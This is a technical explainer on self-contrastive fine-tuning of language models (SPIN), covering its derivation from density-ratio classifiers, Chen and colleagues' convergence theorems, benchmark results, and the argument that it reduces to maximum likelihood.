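# Training a language model to tell its own text from human text: when it recovers the human distribution, stalls or degenerates

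## How a model is trained to tell its own answers from human ones

Self-contrastive fine-tuning trains a language model by comparing its answers with human answers to the same prompts. The model writes an answer to each prompt, and training then changes it so that the human answers score higher than its own. The updated model writes new answers, and the process repeats. Nobody has to grade the answers, because the procedure always treats the human one as better.

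The best-known version is SPIN (Self-Play Fine-Tuning), which Chen, Deng and colleagues introduced in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024). It is still in use, and *FormulaSPIN* (2026) applies it to turning plain-language requests into spreadsheet formulas. Chen and colleagues want the model to produce each possible answer exactly as often as the human source would, but researchers disagree about whether repeated rounds achieve this.

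### Answers as a probability distribution

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a complete answer y with m tokens is the product of these:

p_θ(y|x) = p_θ(y₁|x) · p_θ(y₂|x, y₁) · … · p_θ(y_m|x, y₁, …, y_(m−1))

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same formula, which defines a language model as a probability distribution over answers. To sample an answer, the software draws a token at random according to the computed probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws the token that marks the end. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore differ. Anyone with the parameters can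 also use the formula to compute the model's probability for an answer that a person wrote, and self-contrastive fine-tuning depends on this.

The reference answers also have a distribution, p_data(y|x), which is the probability that the process behind the reference data answers x with y. Nobody can compute this probability, and only samples are available, usually one per prompt. The process doesn't have to be human. Chen and colleagues took their reference answers from UltraChat, a corpus of about 1.4 million dialogues generated with OpenAI's Turbo models, so the "human distribution" in their experiments was that of other language models. The mathematics is the same in either case, and the term "human distribution" covers whatever process supplied the reference answers.

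The ordinary way to move a model toward p_data is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the log-probability of the reference answers and uses no negative examples. Its loss is the average of −log p_θ(y|x) over those answers. This has a neat interpretation in terms of the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution p is from another, q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. KL(p_data ‖ p_θ) equals the average of log p_data minus the average of log p_θ, with both averages taken over p_data. Training cannot change the first average, and SFT raises the second, so minimising the SFT loss also minimises the divergence. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the minimum is reached when p_θ equals p_data.

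So SFT already aims at the human distribution. Chen and colleagues give a practical reason for doing more. When they ran SFT for one more pass over data their model had already trained on, its average score on six benchmarks fell from 58.14 to 57.23.

The value of the KL divergence depends heavily on which distribution comes first. Suppose people answer a question with A half the time and B half the time, while a model says A 99% of the time and B 1%. Then KL(p_data ‖ p_θ) is 1.61 nats, but KL(p_θ ‖ p_data) is only 0.64. As the model's probability of B falls further toward zero, the first grows without limit, while the second never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. Putting p_data first therefore penalises a model heavily for leaving out what people say. The reverse order penalises it for saying things people don't, and only lightly for repeating one good answer.

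A distribution's support is the set of answers to which it gives more than zero probability. Language models normally give every string of tokens some probability, so their support includes every possible answer. But an answer with a probability of one in a trillion will almost certainly not appear in a sample of fifty thousand.

### Why a classifier estimates a ratio

Take a prompt and mix equal numbers of human answers and answers from a frozen copy of the model. The frozen copy is the opponent, with distribution p_t, where t counts the rounds. Now train a classifier D that outputs, for any answer y, the probability that y came from the human source. Logistic loss, the standard choice, rewards the classifier for the log of the probability it gave to the correct label. On average the reward is

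Σ_y [ p_data(y) log D(y) + p_t(y) log(1 − D(y)) ]

If D may be any function at all, its value at one answer does not constrain its value at another, so each term of the sum has its own maximum. Fix an answer and write a for p_data(y) and b for p_t(y). The derivative of a log D + b log(1 − D) is a/D − b/(1 − D), and it vanishes only at D = a/(a + b). The best possible classifier is therefore

D(y) = p_data(y) / [p_data(y) + p_t(y)]

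Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) proved this in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. Dividing D by 1 − D cancels the sum in the denominator and leaves the density ratio, p_data(y)/p_t(y). If people give a certain answer 6% of the time and the opponent gives it 2% of the time, the best classifier assigns a 75% probability to "human". Those are odds of three to one, the same as the ratio of 6% to 2%. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) calls the optimal classifier a "local density-ratio object", since its value at an answer depends only on the two probabilities of that answer.

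This is useful because p_data is unknown. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes, 2022) stresses that the classifier needs only samples from the two distributions, not formulas for them. Multiplying the estimated ratio by p_t(y), which can be computed from the opponent's parameters, gives an estimate of p_data(y). When the two distributions coincide, the ratio is one everywhere and the best classifier does no better than chance.

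Two older methods build on this fact. One is noise-contrastive estimation, which Gutmann and Hyvärinen set out in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (2012). It uses the model itself as the classifier, so fitting the classifier fits the model. The score for a data point is the log of the ratio of its probability under the model to its probability under a fixed noise distribution. Gutmann and Hyvärinen's proof requires the noise distribution to give nonzero probability wherever the data distribution does, because nothing can be inferred about regions with no noise samples for comparison.

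Generative adversarial networks (Goodfellow et al.) pair a generator, which produces samples, with a separate classifier, which labels samples real or fake. The two networks train against each other, and the generator uses the classifier's output to improve.

SPIN makes the model its own classifier, as in noise-contrastive estimation, and keeps changing the source of the fakes, as in adversarial training. Gutmann and Hyvärinen had already tried this combination in simulations in 2010. They used the model from one iteration as the noise for the next and got more accurate estimates than with fixed noise. Gutmann and colleagues explain that the noise at the start of each iteration already has every property of the data that the model has captured, so only the remaining differences can help the classifier. Goodfellow (2014), in *On Distinguishability Criteria for Estimating Generative Models*,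 used a new copy of the model as the noise after every learning step and named the method self-contrastive estimation.

### Removing the separate classifier

How can one network be both the writer and the judge? Chen and colleagues get there in three moves.

They begin with a separate scoring function f(x, y), which should be high for human answers and low for the opponent's. Given f, they ask for the next model p that earns the highest average score without straying too far from the opponent. In symbols, p should maximise the average of f(x, y) over its own answers, minus λ · KL(p ‖ p_t), where the scale λ is a positive number that sets the price of straying. This problem has an exact solution:

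p(y|x) = p_t(y|x) · exp[f(x, y)/λ] / Z(x)

The new model reweights the old one's probabilities, giving more to answers that score well. Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one.

The last move is to read that equation backwards. Solved for the score, it gives f(x, y) = λ log [p(y|x)/p_t(y|x)], plus a term that depends only on the prompt. So instead of training a scoring function and then deriving a model from it, one can restrict the scoring function to this form from the start:

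score of y = λ log [p_θ(y|x) / p_t(y|x)]

Every setting of the parameters θ now defines both a model and a judge, so training the judge also trains the model, and no separate judge network is needed. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same step in terms of imitation learning, where a separate "reward player" normally scores the learner's behaviour. In SPIN, the model and its previous snapshot fill that role together.

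The SPIN loss compares two scores. For each prompt x, let y be the human answer and y′ the opponent's. The loss is the average over prompts of

ℓ( λ log [p_θ(y|x)/p_t(y|x)] − λ log [p_θ(y′|x)/p_t(y′|x)] ), where ℓ(u) = log(1 + e^(−u))

The function ℓ is large when the human answer scores below the opponent's and shrinks toward zero as the human answer scores further above it. Chen and colleagues considered using a linear function instead, but it has no lower bound, so continued training would drive the score of the opponent's answers toward minus infinity.

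Comparing answers in pairs recovers nearly the same thing as the classifier D, which judges answers singly. For any two answers A and B, the probability that A is the human answer and B the model's is proportional to p_data(A) · p_t(B), and the probability of the reverse is proportional to p_data(B) · p_t(A). The best difference in scores is the log of the ratio of these two products, which equals the log density ratio of A minus that of B. The scores therefore match log(p_data/p_t) up to a constant shared by all answers to a prompt. This constant doesn't affect the resulting model, because the model's probabilities must add up to one. With λ = 1, unlimited data and a perfect optimiser, a single round would recover p_data.

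*SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) scores each answer by itself, as in noise-contrastive estimation, unlike methods in the family that compare pairs. Training raises the scores of human answers and lowers those of generated answers independently. This determines the ratio itself, not just differences between ratios.

### One round on one prompt

Chen and colleagues started from zephyr-7b-sft-full, a seven-billion-parameter model already trained with SFT on UltraChat data. They drew 50,000 prompts from the same data. One prompt is a question about which form of transport is most popular with commuters in Southampton.

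The reference answer opens with a disclaimer about having no current data, then names buses as historically the most popular choice and mentions trains and taxis. The opponent, which in the first round is the starting model, answers with figures: 55% of commuters drive, 23% use public transport, 12% cycle and 10% walk. Chen and colleagues suspect that these figures are made up. The loss does not measure accuracy, so the opponent's answer counts as the loser only because the model wrote it.

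Training begins with p_θ equal to p_t. Both log ratios are then zero, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69, for every pair. The first step raises the log-probability of the reference answer and lowers that of the model's answer, with equal weight. Here is how the sums might go for this prompt, with invented log-probabilities and λ = 0.1, the value Chen and colleagues used for most of their training:

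| | Log-probability under opponent | Log-probability after training | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference answer | −60 | −55 | +0.5 |
| Model's own answer | −40 | −50 | −1.0 |

The difference in scores is 1.5 and the loss has dropped to 0.20. As the difference grows, the pair has less effect on the model's updates, and training shifts toward pairs whose scores are still in the wrong order or close together.

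The reference answer now scores well above the model's old answer under the loss, yet the model is still more likely to write the old answer (log-probability −50) than the reference answer (−55). This is possible because the score measures how much an answer's probability has changed since the last round, not how high it is now. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats this mismatch as a defect of SPIN. In the paper's experiments, human answers kept higher scores than generated answers while their log-probabilities fell below those of the generated answers.

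The round ends after two passes over the pairs. The trained model then becomes the new opponent and answers all the prompts again. On Southampton, it now says it has no access to recent statistics, names public transport as the most popular choice, and adds remarks on cycling, cars and taxis, with no percentages. This is closer to the reference, but one hand-picked example is weak evidence, and it is hard to say whether the model became more cautious or only learned to sound cautious. Another example in the same paper suggests the latter. Asked about economic growth in the town of Horsham, the model after three rounds opens with the disclaimer but then cites a growth forecast of 2.3% a year from a supposed consultancy report, while the reference answer gives no figures.

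The experiments depart from the formula in a few ways. From the second round on, Chen and colleagues mixed the previous round's generated answers with the new ones, so half of the opponent's answers came from an older model than the p_t in the loss. They also raised λ from 0.1 to 5.0 for the fourth and last round. Their rounds are long, with about 1,600 training steps in the first and twice that in later ones at their batch size. The opponent stays frozen within each round, whereas Goodfellow's self-contrastive estimation updates it at every step.

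### Three outcomes and four views

Training converges if the divergence between the model's distribution and the human distribution shrinks toward zero over successive rounds. It stalls if the model stops short of the human distribution or keeps shifting near it without settling. It degenerates if the model moves away from the human distribution, produces less varied answers, or assigns less probability to good answers.

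These outcomes are hard to tell apart in practice because p_data is unknown and most experiments report benchmark scores instead. A flat score curve is equally consistent with convergence and stalling. In *FormulaSPIN*, for example, gains level off after three or four rounds, which the paper interprets as agreement with SPIN's convergence theory. But accuracy levelled off near 87% on one set of test requests and 79% on another, and even on the training requests, after filtering, about 12% of the model's formulas still gave a different result from the reference formula. A model that had reached the reference distribution should do better than that, unless the requests are so vague that experts would often disagree about them, so stalling seems the better description. Loss of variety is even easier to miss, because a model that gives the same good answer every time can score very well on a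 test that requires only one.

Chen and colleagues hold that repeated rounds recover the human distribution, because under their assumptions training stops changing the model only when it matches that distribution. A second view is that the procedure is only maximum likelihood in another form. This view is based on Goodfellow's result that, with a new opponent at every step, the expected gradient is half the gradient of the log-likelihood. Wang and colleagues argue in *SPACE* and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* that comparing pairs stalls near the goal, because once the two answers match, the SPIN loss is the same for every model and no longer guides training. The fourth view is a prediction, based on research on model collapse, that learning from its own output degrades a model. Model collapse is the loss of quality and of rare content in models that train repeatedly on generated text as if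 it were real.

Much of the disagreement concerns four questions. Do repeated rounds with a given λ approach the target or overshoot it? Can a classifier estimate the density ratio when the model almost never produces the answers people give, or when the two sets of answers are trivial to tell apart? Does lowering the probability of the model's own answers make its writing more or less varied? And when the human data contain errors, does training on the contrast reproduce, dilute or amplify them?

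## The view that training recovers the human distribution

Chen and colleagues argue that training recovers the human distribution, p_data, using two theorems and an experiment. Theorem 5.2 identifies the point at which repeated training can stop, and Theorem 5.4 gives the exact outcome of one round. They conclude from these theorems that training "naturally converges" to p_data. The proofs are sound, but they do not establish convergence.

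### Where training can stop

Theorem 5.2 applies to any loss function ℓ that is convex, never rises, and slopes downward at zero. The logistic loss qualifies. The theorem also requires that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces p_data exactly. It has two parts:

- If the opponent equals p_data, an unchanged model is a global minimum of the loss for every λ.
- If the opponent differs from p_data, there is some λ for which an unchanged model is not a global minimum.

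The first part follows from a symmetry. For each pair, let u be the score of the human answer minus the score of the opponent's answer, so that the pair's loss is ℓ(u). If the opponent equals p_data, both answers come from the same distribution, so swapping them, which turns u into −u, doesn't change the average loss. The average loss therefore equals the average of ½[ℓ(u) + ℓ(−u)], which can't be less than ℓ(0) because ℓ is convex. An unchanged model gives every answer a score of zero, so its loss is ℓ(0). With the logistic loss, every other distribution does strictly worse because the loss is strictly convex, whereas with a linear loss all models would tie.

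For the second part, Chen and colleagues compare two candidates: the unchanged model and a model equal to p_data. The unchanged model has a loss of ℓ(0) whatever λ is. Call the other model's loss g(λ). At λ = 0 this is also ℓ(0), since every score is multiplied by zero. Its slope there is

g′(0) = ℓ′(0) · [ KL(p_data ‖ p_t) + KL(p_t ‖ p_data) ]

Both divergences appear because the average of log(p_data/p_t) is KL(p_data ‖ p_t) over human answers and −KL(p_t ‖ p_data) over the opponent's answers. If the distributions differ, the sum in brackets is positive. Since ℓ′(0) is negative by assumption, g falls as λ rises from zero. For every small enough λ, the model equal to p_data therefore has a lower loss than the opponent, so the opponent does not minimize the loss.

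The earlier question, which people answer with A or B equally often while the model says A 99% of the time, illustrates how small λ must be. With the logistic loss, the unchanged model's loss is 0.69. A model that matched people would have a loss of 0.59 at λ = 0.1 and 0.37 at λ = 1. At a λ of about 15 the advantage disappears, and beyond that the matching model has a higher loss than the unchanged one. This happens because the person occasionally says A when the opponent says B. The matching model scores such pairs in the wrong order, and a large λ magnifies the penalty.

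Theorem 5.2 guarantees that a small enough λ exists, but the threshold depends on p_data, which nobody knows, so we can't tell from the theorem alone whether the λ in a given experiment is small enough.

### The exact result of one round

For the logistic loss, Theorem 5.4 largely removes this weakness. The earlier comparison of two answers A and B gave the best score for an answer as log(p_data/p_t), plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Chen and colleagues prove this by minimising a ℓ(v) + b ℓ(−v), where v is the score of A minus the score of B, a is the frequency of pairs in which A is the human answer, and b is the frequency of the reverse pairs. The minimum lies at v = log(a/b). Setting SPIN's score, λ log(p_θ/p_t), equal to the best score and solving for the new model gives the theorem:

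p_(t+1)(y|x) ∝ p_t(y|x) · [ p_data(y|x) / p_t(y|x) ]^(1/λ)

The symbol ∝ means that the right side needs a constant factor to make the probabilities add up to one. On a log scale, the new model is a weighted average of the old model and p_data, with weight 1/λ on p_data. At λ = 1 the old model gets no weight, so one round recovers p_data. At λ = 2 one round moves the model halfway to p_data on the log scale. If people split evenly between two answers and the model splits 80 to 20, one round at λ = 2 brings the model to about 67 to 33, and a second brings it to about 59 to 41.

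If the opponent p_t gives every answer some probability, the formula returns p_t only when p_t equals p_data. So if the model can represent the blend, an opponent that differs from p_data does not minimize the loss at any positive λ. The threshold of 15 in the A-or-B example came from comparing the opponent only with p_data. When λ is above 15, a model that moves a small part of the way from the opponent toward p_data has a lower loss than either.

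Chen and colleagues add that the update "tends to" raise an answer's probability where the model gives it too little and lower it where the model gives it too much. The qualifier is needed because the update can also change a probability that was already right. Suppose people choose three answers 10%, 60% and 30% of the time, and the model chooses them 60%, 10% and 30% of the time. One round at λ = 2 produces about 31%, 31% and 38%. The first two probabilities are now much closer to the human ones, but the third has become too high, and a later round has to bring it back down.

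The same derivation shows that the lowest loss any model can reach in a round is log 2 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two distributions: the pairs in their true order (human answer first) and the same pairs reversed. This divergence is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. The lowest loss is log 2 when the opponent matches p_data, because order then carries no information, and it can fall close to zero when the opponent is far from p_data. One can therefore measure progress by training on some pairs and computing the loss on pairs the model has not seen. If that loss is clearly below log 2, the opponent has not yet matched p_data.

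### What the theorems leave open

Theorems 5.2 and 5.4 show that p_data is the stopping point for SPIN, but neither shows that successive rounds get closer to it. A process can have exactly one stopping point and never reach it. For example, repeated multiplication by −2 leaves only zero unchanged, but a sequence that starts at 1 continues −2, 4, −8 and so on. Whether SPIN gets closer to p_data depends on λ. In their analysis of SPIN as imitation learning, Li and colleagues later proved that the rounds get closer if every update is exact and λ is at least 1, but Chen and colleagues mostly used 0.1.

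Other convergence results cover similar methods or weaker goals. In *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) derived an algorithm much like SPIN from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from examples of good behaviour. They proved that it converges in finite time, which they present as an advantage over SPIN. But it converges to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, which need not be p_data. The 2026 imitation-learning analysis also guarantees that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds, but only for the average of all K models and assuming a linear loss with bounded scores. In practice people use the last model, and SPIN's scores have no bound.

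The theorems also assume that the model can represent the required distributions. For Theorem 5.2 this is p_data, and for Theorem 5.4 it is the blend of p_data and p_t in every round. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the chosen family may not contain a language model that matches the ideal update. A seven-billion-parameter network probably can't reproduce exactly how a much larger model answers, let alone how thousands of different people do. At best, training then reaches the available distribution that is closest according to the loss, and the theorems don't cover that case.

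A further assumption is that each round finds the global minimum. The logistic loss is convex in the difference between two scores, but those scores are complicated functions of billions of parameters, so ordinary training is not guaranteed to find it.

The assumption of unlimited data may be the most important. The symmetry argument averages over every answer that people or the opponent might give, but in practice SPIN has only one pair of answers per prompt. Even if the opponent already equalled p_data, the model could still lower its loss on 50,000 fixed pairs by memorising which answer in each pair has the human label. As the score differences grew, each pair's loss would fall toward zero and the model would move away from p_data. So with finite data, training is not guaranteed to stop at p_data. Short training and a small learning rate limit the damage, but neither is part of the proof.

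The theorems also assume that all the generated answers come from the current opponent, but Chen and colleagues mixed in answers from the previous round. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) examines a related practice called fictitious play, which generally means training against a mixture of past opponents. Fictitious play helped SPIN most in writing, role-play and science questions. Mixing may well be good practice, but the exact update formula does not apply to it.

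### The main experiment

Chen and colleagues ran four rounds on zephyr-7b-sft-full, using the 50,000 UltraChat prompts. Their main measure was Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six benchmarks. Most of the change comes from TruthfulQA, whose questions people often answer with popular misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The other four test commonsense reasoning, science and general knowledge. MT-Bench, a separate test, uses GPT-4 to grade open-ended answers out of ten.

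| Model | Average of six | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Mean of other four | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 58.14 | 43.73 | 26.76 | 69.59 | 5.94 |
| After round 1 | 60.80 | 49.18 | 35.10 | 70.13 | 6.46 |
| After round 2 | 62.12 | 55.17 | 35.78 | 70.45 | 6.65 |
| After round 3 | 62.97 | 54.91 | 38.06 | 71.22 | 6.78 |
| After round 4 | 63.16 | 54.90 | 38.97 | 71.28 | – |
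| Preference training | 61.31 | 55.19 | 33.43 | 69.81 | – |

The last row is a model that started from the same point and was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses a loss of the same form as SPIN's, but on pairs of answers that a judge has ranked, in this case about 62,000 pairs ranked by GPT-4. SPIN scored below this model after one round and above it after two without using a judge, though all four rounds took about 36 hours on a machine with eight A100 GPUs. The model also seems to learn somewhat different things from the two methods, since applying DPO after the fourth SPIN round raised the average further, to 64.05.

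These are real improvements, and the extra pass of SFT on the same source of data had produced none. But TruthfulQA and GSM8K account for almost four-fifths of the total gain over four rounds. Scores fell slightly on two of the other benchmarks, from 74.19 to 73.72 on Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, and from 60.92 to 59.99 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

The gains also shrink each round, from 2.66 points to 1.32, 0.85 and then 0.19. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had reached a limiting point. Convergence would produce this pattern, but so would their training schedule. They cut the peak learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value for the last two rounds, and in the last round they also raised λ, which they say makes updates smaller. These changes would have slowed the model's progress even if it were still far from p_data.

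Chen and colleagues also tested whether one long round could replace several short ones by training for more passes on the first round's pairs. Most of the improvement came in the first two passes, and the extra passes never matched the score after round 2. This suggests that fresh answers from the improved model matter, although the second round also had twice as many pairs. *IRIS* (Liao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for a variant of SPIN that uses a different loss. The average score on ten benchmarks reached about 42.1 after five passes over fixed answers, compared with 43.1 after a second round with new answers.

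### What the model was learning to match

The "human" answers in this experiment come from UltraChat, a dataset that Ding and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*. They created it by having two copies of ChatGPT Turbo talk to each other, one playing the user and the other answering. ChatGPT also wrote most of the opening questions, working from lists of topics it had written itself or from the names of well-known people, places and things. Human writing enters the data mainly through web page passages included in the opening message for some tasks, such as summarising and rewriting. Ding and colleagues then removed excessively polite user messages to make the conversations more realistic. Chen and colleagues used only the first question and answer of each conversation.

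This explains the disclaimer in the reference answer about Southampton. Few people would begin that way.

So the experiment tests whether a small model can become more like a stronger one. That makes the benchmark gains easier to explain, because ChatGPT was much better than the starting model at maths and at avoiding popular misconceptions, and imitating it should help with both. The target may also be easier to match, because ChatGPT, like the student, generates text one token at a time from a probability distribution, while a collection of human answers combines many writers with different knowledge and habits. Success with UltraChat is therefore weak evidence that the method would recover a distribution of real human answers.

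Benchmark averages do not measure the distance between two distributions. The clearest example is TruthfulQA, which consists of questions that many people get wrong, so a model that reproduced the public's answers perfectly would repeat their mistakes and score badly. GSM8K checks only the final answer, so a model could get every problem right in a style that no human source would use. The loss on unseen pairs would have tested the claim more directly, as would a classifier trained from scratch to tell the final model's answers from the reference answers.

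### Later tests

Li and colleagues (2026) ran SPIN again on three models with up to 14 billion parameters and compared it with SFT on the same 50,000 UltraChat samples, using five random seeds. Averaged over four benchmarks, three rounds of SPIN scored 0.1 points below SFT on Qwen3-4B, 0.2 above on Mistral-7B and 0.1 above on Qwen3-14B. Differences this small give little reason to prefer SPIN. SPIN did better in maths, beating SFT on GSM8K by 0.6 points with Qwen3-4B and by 2.2 with Mistral-7B. The original study also found a gain on GSM8K, but it was 12 points. Part of the difference arises because Chen and colleagues measured their gain from a model that had already been through SFT, while Li and colleagues tested SPIN as an alternative to SFT.

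Liao and colleagues tested SPIN with its original starting model on ten mostly harder benchmarks. Its average score peaked in the third of five rounds and then declined.

There is less evidence for this view when people wrote the target text. In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B to write like particular authors, using fewer than ten examples of each author's emails, blog posts or news articles. Like SPIN, their method, DITTO, treats human examples as better than anything the model writes. Unlike SPIN, it keeps the reference model in the loss fixed instead of replacing it every round, and it ranks answers from later versions of the model above those from earlier ones. DITTO's win rate was 11 points higher than that of SFT and 20.2 points higher than that of SPIN, so SPIN was about nine points behind SFT.

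This was a hard test for SPIN, which Shaikh and colleagues describe as a method for datasets with thousands of examples. With fewer than ten, a model can easily memorise which texts are human, as in the finite-data problem above. DITTO's results suggest that the basic contrast can still be useful on human writing if something keeps the model from overfitting the few examples. They don't show whether SPIN would recover the distribution of a large and varied group of human writers.

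## The view that this is maximum likelihood in another form

In 2026, Li, Zhang and colleagues compared SPIN with SFT on the same 50,000 samples and found almost no difference in average scores. Goodfellow's 2014 result on self-contrastive estimation suggests a reason. If training replaces the opponent with a copy of the current model before every step, the model's own answers contribute nothing to the gradient on average, so the expected gradient points in the same direction as the maximum-likelihood gradient, which SFT follows.

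### Goodfellow's proof

Self-contrastive estimation uses the classifier D(y) = p_θ(y)/[p_θ(y) + p_t(y)], with the model in place of the unknown p_data. Training maximises the classifier's average reward, which is now

V(θ) = E_data[ log p_θ − log(p_θ + p_t) ] + E_t[ log p_t − log(p_θ + p_t) ]

Here E_data and E_t are averages over human answers and the opponent's answers.

Just before a step, p_t is a copy of p_θ, so D is ½ for every answer. The copy is frozen, so we have to differentiate V with p_t fixed and only then use the fact that the two are equal. Substituting D = ½ before differentiating would make V a constant, −2 log 2, with a gradient of zero, because it would treat the opponent p_t as changing whenever the model does.

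Take the opponent's answers first. With ∇ for the gradient with respect to θ, their term contributes

−Σ_y p_t · ∇p_θ/(p_θ + p_t) = −½ Σ_y ∇p_θ = −½ ∇(Σ_y p_θ) = 0

The last step holds because probabilities always add up to one. Any change that makes some answers more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount. The human answers contribute

E_data[ ∇log p_θ − ½ ∇log p_θ ] = ½ E_data[ ∇log p_θ ]

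This is half the maximum-likelihood gradient, and a higher learning rate makes up for the half.

The objectives still differ. Maximum likelihood optimizes one fixed function, whereas self-contrastive estimation builds a new function at every step. Each new function starts at −2 log 2, so this value doesn't measure progress.

Gutmann and colleagues give a shorter proof that also explains when the model's own samples are useful. Many statistical models define probabilities only up to an unknown constant, and samples from the model help estimate how that constant changes with the parameters. A language model's probabilities already add up to one, so its samples only make the gradient noisier.

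The result does not hold for generative adversarial networks, where the model being trained is the generator. The generator tries to lower the average of log(1 − D) over its own samples, where D is the discriminator's output. Let r be the probability of a sample under the data divided by its probability under the generator. To follow the likelihood gradient, the generator would need a loss of −r for each sample, but the best discriminator gives a loss of −log(1 + r). At r = 100 these are −100 and −4.6, so adversarial training rewards the generator far less for answers it produces too rarely. A discriminator with output 1 − e^(−r) would make the gradients match, although Goodfellow concludes that none can. Training a discriminator to tell the two sources apart does not produce that output.

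### The first step of a SPIN round

SPIN compares answers in pairs, but the same argument works. Let u again be the difference in scores between the human answer y and the opponent's answer y′. The gradient of the loss for one pair is

−λ w [ ∇log p_θ(y) − ∇log p_θ(y′) ], where w = 1/(1 + e^u)

At the start of a round all scores are zero, so w is ½. The second gradient averages to zero over the model's own answers, which leaves λ/2 times the SFT gradient, or one-twentieth of it when λ = 0.1. This probably slows training very little, because Chen and colleagues used RMSProp, an optimiser that divides gradients by a running measure of their recent size. A constant factor therefore largely cancels.

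Subtracting the gradient on the model's own answers adds noise, even when that gradient averages to zero. Suppose a model answers A 80% of the time and B 20%, and a single parameter sets the log-odds of A. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.2 for A and −0.8 for B, which averages to zero over the model's answers but is never zero for a single sample. When the model is close to p_data, human and generated answers produce about equally variable gradients, so subtracting one from the other roughly doubles the variance. On its first step, SPIN is therefore a noisier version of SFT that uses more compute.

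Even this equivalence depends on how the answers are sampled. If sampling favours likely answers, as it does at a low temperature, the second gradient no longer averages to zero and training makes those answers less likely. From the second round on, half of the generated answers in Chen and colleagues' experiment came from an older model. Their gradient doesn't average to zero either, so even the first step moves the model away from its earlier behaviour.

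### What changes after the first step

The equivalence is exact only for the first of the roughly 1,600 steps in SPIN's first round. Once p_θ has moved away from p_t, the opponent's answers affect the average update, pushing the model further from the frozen copy. Gutmann and colleagues note that training against an old opponent still gives a valid estimator but no longer follows the likelihood gradient. With λ = 1, unlimited data and a flexible enough model, SPIN and SFT have the same optimum but approach it through different updates.

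The difference is easiest to see when the classifier scores answers singly, as in *SPACE*. Since the average of ∇log p_θ over the model's current distribution is zero, we can write the SFT gradient (in the direction that raises likelihood) as

Σ_y [ p_data(y) − p_θ(y) ] ∇log p_θ(y)

The contrastive gradient is the same sum with each term multiplied by p_t(y)/[p_t(y) + p_θ(y)]. Wang and colleagues state a similar formula with p_t instead of p_θ inside the brackets, but it is correct only at the start of a round. After that, the gradient it gives would not generally vanish at p_data.

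The multiplier starts at ½ for every answer. It falls to ¼ if the answer has become three times as likely since the round began, and rises to ¾ if the answer has become a third as likely. Errors therefore count for less on answers that training has already made more likely. The multipliers don't change the end point if the model can match p_data exactly, but otherwise they affect which approximation it reaches.

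SPIN gives each pair of a reference answer and the model's own answer a single weight, w. In the Southampton example, which uses invented numbers, the score difference of 1.5 reduces w from 0.50 to 0.18. SFT has no comparable weight, so the gradient from a reference answer shrinks only as the model becomes nearly certain of the answer's tokens.

The scale λ determines how soon w shrinks. w falls to ¼ when u reaches log 3, or about 1.1. This takes a change in the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities of 0.22 nats at λ = 5, 1.1 nats at λ = 1, and 11 nats at λ = 0.1. A small λ therefore keeps the weights nearly constant for longer. During that time the loss is almost linear, and training keeps raising the log-probabilities of the reference answers and lowering those of the old generated ones at close to full strength.

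SFT and SPIN also differ when data is finite. The SFT loss on a fixed dataset is lowest when the model gives all its probability to the answers in that dataset, so repeated passes encourage memorisation. SPIN can memorise too, and it also reuses the same generated answers on every pass within a round. The second pass therefore repeats the random errors from sampling those answers instead of averaging them out. A new round replaces them with fresh samples.

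More generated answers per prompt should make contrastive training more like SFT, because the noise averages out and, in *SPACE*, the multipliers all approach one. Wang and colleagues tried one, three and seven generated answers for each reference answer. Average scores on ten benchmarks were 50.18, 51.25 and 51.06 after the first round, and 51.83, 51.83 and 51.75 after the third. Moving toward the likelihood gradient apparently did no harm, but training with more answers took two to four times as long.

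The clearest sign that SPIN departs from maximum likelihood is that it lowered the average log-probability of the reference answers, which SFT raises, during the first round of Wang and colleagues' experiment in the same paper. The gap in scores still grew because SPIN lowered the log-probability of the generated answers faster. The two kinds of answer often share phrases, so training that makes one less likely can easily affect the other. The expected first step raises the likelihood of the reference answers, so the decline probably comes from later steps against the frozen opponent.

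### Supervised fine-tuning as inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning does not necessarily avoid this equivalence, even though it learns a reward from the demonstrations instead of copying them. On its first step, SPIN reduces the same divergence as SFT, KL(p_data ‖ p_θ). Sun (2024) links SFT to this divergence in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which treats each token as an action and each answer as a sequence of actions. SFT is then behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation. To minimise the reverse divergence, Sun proposes adversarial training with a discriminator.

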